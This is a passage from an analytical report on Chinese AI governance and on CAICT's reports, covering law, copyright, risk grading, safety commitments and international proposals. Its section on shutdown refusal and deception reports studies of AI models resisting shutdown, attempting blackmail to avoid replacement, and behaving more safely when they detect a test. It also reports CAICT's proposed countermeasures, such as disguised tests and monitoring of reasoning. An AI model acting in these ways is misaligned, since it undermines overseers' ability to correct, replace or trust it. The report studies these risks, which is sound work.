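The Blue Book recommends in its final chapter that China move ahead with an AI Law covering industrial development, ethics and "red lines". Three years later, China still had no such law. The State Council kept a draft in its legislative plan for 2024, but its 2025 plan referred only to legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. In July 2026, however, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up work on the AI Law, according to Merits & Tree.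 On 3 November the agency again promised faster AI legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

China has meanwhile revised its Cybersecurity Law to cover AI, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Xinhua's *中国经济面面观丨中国方案，如何让AI行稳致远* (2026). The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It touches on industry and ethics, two of the three subjects that CAICT wanted in an AI Law, but mainly as goals for the state, and it does not specify what developers must not build. More specific duties still come from regulations such as the interim measures on humanlike interaction services, which took effect in July 2026.

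### The copyright question

CAICT also wants a change to the Copyright Law. Developers train models on so many works that they can hardly show that a statutory licence or fair use covers each one. Training without permission may therefore infringe authors' rights to control copying, adaptation and online distribution. CAICT cites Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI over millions of photographs. It also cites C4, a dataset used to train Google and Meta models. C4 drew on at least 27 websites that the American government had identified as markets for pirated or counterfeit goods.

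CAICT's proposed solution is to add "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections of material, to the uses that the law permits without the author's consent. The recommendation takes up half a sentence and leaves out the hard question of what authors would get in return. In the EU, for example, they can opt out of commercial text and data mining. An exception for training would also not settle the problem of output that closely resembles an existing work. CAICT warns that users as well as companies may be liable for such output.

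Chinese courts have had to judge such output under existing law. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI company liable because its service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and ordered it to prevent further infringing pictures. The court declined to order the company to remove Ultraman images from the training data, because the company had not trained the model itself. It therefore did not decide whether training on protected works is lawful.

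Lawyers still considered the matter risky in 2026. Han Kun's newsletter, *汉坤专递* (2026), included an article on the legal risks of generative AI's inputs and outputs. Xinhua's August 2026 overview of Chinese AI governance mentions no copyright exception, although it is a short feature and may omit one.

### Sandboxes, grading and outside evaluators

Under the remaining proposals, companies in media, education and medicine would first try out governance measures in regulatory sandboxes. Regulators would use the results to draw up a list of large models graded by risk, and would revise it as circumstances changed.

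Regulators have made some progress on sandboxes. The CAC's December 2025 draft of the measures on humanlike interaction provided for a sandbox platform where companies could test the safety of their products. CAICT's plan was broader, because its sandboxes were also meant to help regulators learn what rules each industry needed. In an article they finished revising in May 2025, Liu and Yang were still recommending sandboxes for generative AI, combined with industry self-regulation.

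Grading has advanced further in official proposals than in the filing system. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) recommends classifying AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and testing them according to risk. It also recommends registering systems that exceed a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, or that are used in particular industries. This would cover a very capable model that the public never uses. But the framework is guidance, and in November 2026 the CAC still described filing and registration as procedures for services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability.

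CAICT's plan for a national testing platform included checks for hidden "backdoors" in models, resistance to attack and explainability, and official datasets for training and testing. The CAC's new filing system is national, but the notice describes it as a place to submit and look up filings and doesn't mention testing. Under TC260's requirements, the company runs the tests itself or chooses an outside evaluator.

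CAICT proposed that outside evaluators meet minimum qualifications in staff, tools and facilities, and be reviewed every year. CAICT sells AI tests, so it would be a natural candidate but would have a conflict of interest, as would a company that evaluates itself. The Blue Book does not list independence from the companies under evaluation as a qualification, even though it notes that the EU's draft law required this of assessors of high-risk systems.

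The last proposal was for regulators to reduce or waive the liability of companies with good compliance systems, and to give those with clear achievements in governing large models preference in state projects and public procurement. The amended Cybersecurity Law allows lighter penalties, or none, for offenders who undo the harm they caused or promptly correct minor violations, but CAICT wanted to reward precautions taken before an offence. CAICT's version would be easier to abuse, because its evaluation would focus on "formal elements" such as a company's compliance organisation and its system for monitoring risks. A company could have all of these and still release an unsafe model.

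## CAICT's governance reports from December 2023 to October 2026

### Ethics and risk management, 2023–2024

A month after the Blue Book, CAICT published its first report on AI ethics, the *AI Ethics Governance Research Report*. It came from two other parts of the institute, the Intellectual Property and Innovation Development Centre and the Science and Technology Ethics Research Centre. In it, CAICT extends the Blue Book's case for soft law, arguing that ethics is more about what AI ought to achieve than about the minimum a company must do, and that ethical rules can change as quickly as the technology.

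The ethics report examines three uses of AI. For generated content, the main concerns are fraud, leaked data and copyright. In one case, criminals in Canada used cloned voices and pictures to take money from at least eight elderly people within three days. For self-driving cars, the concerns are who is responsible for an accident and whether an algorithm may choose between lives. For medicine, the concerns are weak human supervision, leaks of patient data, and models that doctors don't fully understand. CAICT cites a draft rule from Beijing's health authority that would stop AI from replacing doctors or writing prescriptions.

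The self-driving cases contain mistakes. CAICT writes that a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian seven feet at 20 miles an hour in October 2023, but it was about 20 feet at seven miles an hour. CAICT's account of a fatal Uber crash ends with the 2020 charge against the safety driver and omits that she had pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received probation.

The ethics report compares four governments. It describes the United States as favouring markets and innovation, and the EU as turning ethical principles into law. It highlights Germany's work on particular applications. A German commission proposed five levels of risk for algorithms, from no special measures to a complete ban, and the country's ethics code for self-driving cars forbids them to choose victims by age or sex. For Singapore, the report describes AI Verify, a toolkit that combines technical tests with checks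 on a company's procedures.

CAICT then proposes four levels for China:

- Applications with almost no ethical impact would go through simplified procedures.
- Those with some impact would have to meet ethical requirements and undergo a risk assessment, with clear responsibilities.
- High-risk applications with broad and lasting effects would face stricter supervision.
- For applications with unacceptable effects, regulators would consider a ban.

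This resembles the EU's scheme. The Blue Book had proposed a graded list of large models, whereas the ethics report grades applications. The ethics report gives no examples for any level and doesn't say who would assign the levels. Trial measures that ten Chinese government departments had already issued in October 2023 are more concrete. They require a second ethics review for seven kinds of research and development, including some highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health.

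The ethics report omits the Blue Book's warnings about AI surpassing humans and causing a catastrophe. It mentions that self-learning machines might become uncontrollable, but it discusses growing autonomy mostly through philosophical questions, such as whether an AI system could be conscious or have legal status.

CAICT's next work on the subject was its 2024 AI Governance Blue Book, which it later named as one of two sources for its general account of what AI governance requires. In December 2024, its AI institute published the *AI Risk Governance Report*, a guide for companies. The 2023 Blue Book had mostly advised regulators, but CAICT now argued that industry had to do more because laws take a long time to write and governments struggle to enforce rules on open models that circulate worldwide. CAICT also argued that when a company adapts another developer's model, both may lack a full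 understanding of the system.

The guide has four steps:

1. **System governance.** The company sets up a risk team under a senior manager, trains its staff and vets its suppliers.
2. **Identification.** It looks for "inherent" risks in data, models, software and hardware, and for "derived" risks that arise when people use the system. One method is red teaming, in which testers imitate attackers.
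3. **Assessment.** It estimates how likely each harm is and how much damage it would do, compares this with the risk it is prepared to accept, and assigns a high, medium or low priority.
4. **Response.** If a high-priority risk would be serious and hard to reduce soon, the company delays or cancels the release. It can reduce other risks, insure against some financial losses, and accept and monitor the low-priority risks.

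CAICT now lists the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons as a danger to all humanity, alongside AI's energy use. The 2023 Blue Book had mentioned such weapons only as an American concern. CAICT's evidence is partly wrong. It writes that OpenAI found its o1 model to carry the highest level of risk in this area, but OpenAI rated the risk "medium", the second-lowest of four levels. That was the highest rating OpenAI had given any of its models up to then.

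The four steps are also poorly suited to catastrophic risks. A company can estimate the chance of a data leak from past leaks, but it has no comparable record for an AI-assisted biological attack. CAICT acknowledged in January 2026 that the probability of such misuse is hard to calculate. Under the guide, each company also decides how much risk to accept, even though other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

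### Shutdown refusal and deception

CAICT's next major report, published in January 2026, is called an *AI Safety Governance Blue Book* on its cover and a *Research Report* for 2025 on its title page. It lists no particular unit as its author. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile, China Unicom and the Postal Savings Bank of China, among others, for their help. The report also presents most of them as examples of good practice, so its examples are not an independent sample.

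The framework has "two horizontals and three verticals". The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the stages at which a company should apply both: development, deployment and use. Developers clean the training data, align the model and test it. Before release, companies secure the cloud servers and software and add filters, and during use they control access and watch for faults. Separate chapters cover finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecommunications. In energy, for instance, an AI system that schedules work in a mine must explain its decision and pass a second check against safety rules.

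The strongest new material concerns loss of control. CAICT cites three pieces of foreign or academic research:

- Palisade Research, an American group, found that OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in seven of 100 tests, even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail to avoid replacement in 84% of runs of a safety test.
- *Evaluation Faking*, a study of large reasoning models, found that they may behave more safely when they recognise a test.

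This is much better evidence than the 2023 Blue Book's single story about a chatbot threatening a user. But Anthropic invented the blackmail scenario and designed it to leave the model few options other than blackmail or accepting its replacement. The result therefore shows that the model could behave this way, but not that it often would in ordinary use.

CAICT recommends that testers mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, to keep it from behaving well only in tests. It also recommends disguising tests as routine tasks to find out whether the model is hiding dangerous abilities, and monitoring its written reasoning as well as its answers.

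All this takes up about two of the 44 pages. CAICT says at the start that the world has moved from general worries about AI to practical risks that hold back industry. It cites the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as an example. CAICT also mentions an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, but describes it only as a warning of great risks. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

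CAICT's summary of the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, has a similar problem. It lists persuasion among the risks the framework tracks, but OpenAI had removed persuasion and added AI self-improvement. Chinese companies that relied on the summary would miss self-improvement, the category most closely connected with loss of control.

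The report includes one set of test results from CAICT's own AI institute. Language models hallucinated at least 10% of the time, and models that also handle images or other media at least 30%. These figures support CAICT's view that hallucination is widespread, but they can't help a buyer choose a model because CAICT does not name the models or describe the questions.

For the short and medium term, CAICT's priorities are the origin of content, explainability, company management and industry-specific tests. It leaves loss of control to the "distant future", when AI might surpass human intelligence or even become self-aware. CAICT considers it very uncertain whether such systems would act in humanity's interests. This timetable is hard to reconcile with the experiments earlier in the report, which all involved existing models.

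### From CAICT to Qiushi

In October 2026 CAICT and the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, published *中国的人工智能行业治理：理念、实践和意义*, a report on China's AI governance. According to CAICT's abstract, it describes the values, institutions, priorities and practical experience of Chinese governance and explains their significance for the world. Its stated purpose is to promote international exchange on rules. The abstract mentions many kinds of "risks and challenges" without naming any, and repeats the principle of giving development and safety equal weight. The report's stated purpose and its link to the foreign ministry suggest that it is more a work of diplomacy than a guide for regulators or companies.

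By then China's leaders were speaking more openly about control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, according to People's Daily's *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026). The newspaper explains this in fairly mild terms, saying that algorithms must not replace human value judgements and that nobody should use the technology to manipulate society or infringe people's rights.

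In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went considerably further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

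The essay differs from CAICT's January report mainly in urgency. CAICT had already described models that resisted shutdown, but it placed the fundamental danger far in the future and spent most of its pages on ordinary company problems. Attention to severe risks rose and fell across CAICT's reports. These risks appeared in the 2023 Blue Book, almost disappeared from the ethics report, returned in 2024 as weapons misuse, and had experimental support by 2026. There is no evidence that CAICT's work led to the Qiushi essay, and an essay does not by itself require a company to test for anything.

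### Commitments and tests

CAICT has more direct influence on companies through the AI Industry Alliance, which it runs. In December 2024, it drafted and published the *AI Safety Commitments* through the alliance, and 22 companies had signed them by the time of the January 2026 report. The commitments cover risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research on frontier safety. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their practices, such as how they organised their safety teams and responded to emergencies. CAICT also led work on a *China AI Safety Commitments Framework*, released at that month's World AI Conference, which put more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks.

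The companies chose what to disclose. CAICT suggests that future testing could confirm whether the disclosures are true, which implies that nobody was checking them systematically. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies also made voluntary commitments. CAICT reports that they promised to set risk thresholds and to halt development or deployment if the danger was too great. CAICT's summary of the Chinese commitments mentions no such threshold.

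CAICT has also expanded its AI Safety Benchmark for large models. When the alliance launched it in April 2024, it had more than 500,000 test inputs on content safety, covering forbidden content, information leaks and social ethics. It later grew to more than a million items, and over 30 organisations took part. A separate part tests models that write code, with more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. The 2025 version covers five areas: content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks. The inclusion of frontier risks is a sign that CAICT had begun to address severe risks in its practical work as well as its reports. The January report does not include scores for individual models, so it is unclear how demanding the frontier tests are.

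### The Blue Book's three international proposals

The 2023 Blue Book recommended joint testing, help for developing countries, and an intergovernmental body to consult on AI and assess it. By 2026, joint testing had progressed less than the other two.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly assigned consultation to a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and assessment to a new independent scientific panel. The panel reviews research and does not license or inspect models. The first dialogue took place shortly before the 2026 Shanghai conference. Li Lecheng, the MIIT minister, led the Chinese delegation and offered help with AI technology, especially to countries in the global South, according to Science and Technology Daily's *中国智慧闪耀全球人工智能治理* (2026).

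China has also promoted a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries, about 15% of the UN's membership, signed the agreement to establish it and became founding members, Xinhua reported. The organisation is open to all countries. It fits the Blue Book's call for an intergovernmental body, but Xinhua's article describes its role as practical cooperation and building countries' capabilities, and doesn't mention assessing models.

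China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training courses over five years, according to CCTV News. If China divided them equally among the more than 130 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, each would get about seven a year. This could help small groups of officials but would do little to reduce a national shortage of skills.

MIIT also helped to guide an *International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan*, published at the Shanghai conference. Xinhua reported that MIIT promised to work with developing countries on ethics governance, and that the plan calls for risk grading and agile governance. Both terms also appear in CAICT's reports, but the article does not mention CAICT, so the overlap does not prove that CAICT wrote the plan. The plan asks governments to act according to their own circumstances but does not require them to act.

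Joint testing has advanced least. In 2024 CAICT suggested that industry organisations test models with their foreign counterparts, since industry organisations can work across borders more easily than regulators. CAICT had already joined a project with the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency), Adobe, Microsoft and others, but that project develops standards for watermarks and deepfake detection and is not joint testing. Common standards would make test results easier to compare.

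Governments have been cautious too. China did not sign the Seoul statement in which 11 parties, including Britain and the United States, agreed to cooperate through their AI safety institutes. In June 2026 Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of China's economic planning agency, said only that China would "explore" cooperation on AI regulation, according to Science and Technology Daily.

### Foreign readers

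Jeffrey Ding translated only the last two chapters of the Blue Book into English, so readers who rely on his translation miss the sections on loss of control and value alignment, as well as the survey of foreign governments, which contains factual errors. The choice makes sense for readers interested in Chinese regulation, but it makes the book seem more administrative than it is. CSET's introduction to its translation of CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) calls the institute "a Chinese think tank" and does not mention its ministry.

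Analysts also disagree about how much such reports reveal about future policy. If CAICT is as influential as Sheehan believes, its recommendations may be early signs of policy. They are weaker evidence if agencies compete in the way DigiChina emphasizes. The two views are compatible, but they support different degrees of confidence that a CAICT recommendation will become policy when the CAC would have to carry it out.

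The Jamestown Foundation objects that China's state-centred international proposals give little attention to nongovernmental groups and individual rights. CAICT's 2024 risk report is a partial exception because it gives industry organisations an important cross-border role. But the industry organisation CAICT knows best is its own AI Industry Alliance, so the kind of industry participation it has in mind is still closely tied to the state.

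Some foreign experts are more favourable. Mark Nitzberg, who runs an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Shanghai that his centre regularly met the drafters of Chinese rules and regarded the rules as examples, according to the state broadcaster CCTV News. CCTV had good reason to choose approving comments, but the meetings he described give outsiders information that published reports can't. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) also draws on observations by analysts who travelled to the conference.

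Joint publications are especially hard to interpret. CAICT was one of 15 institutions that launched the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024), along with several universities, a police university and the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, lists two CAICT researchers, Guo Sumin and Hu Naying, as contributors, but that list includes people who only supplied comments. Neither publication is good evidence of CAICT's own position unless CAICT has made the same argument under its own name.
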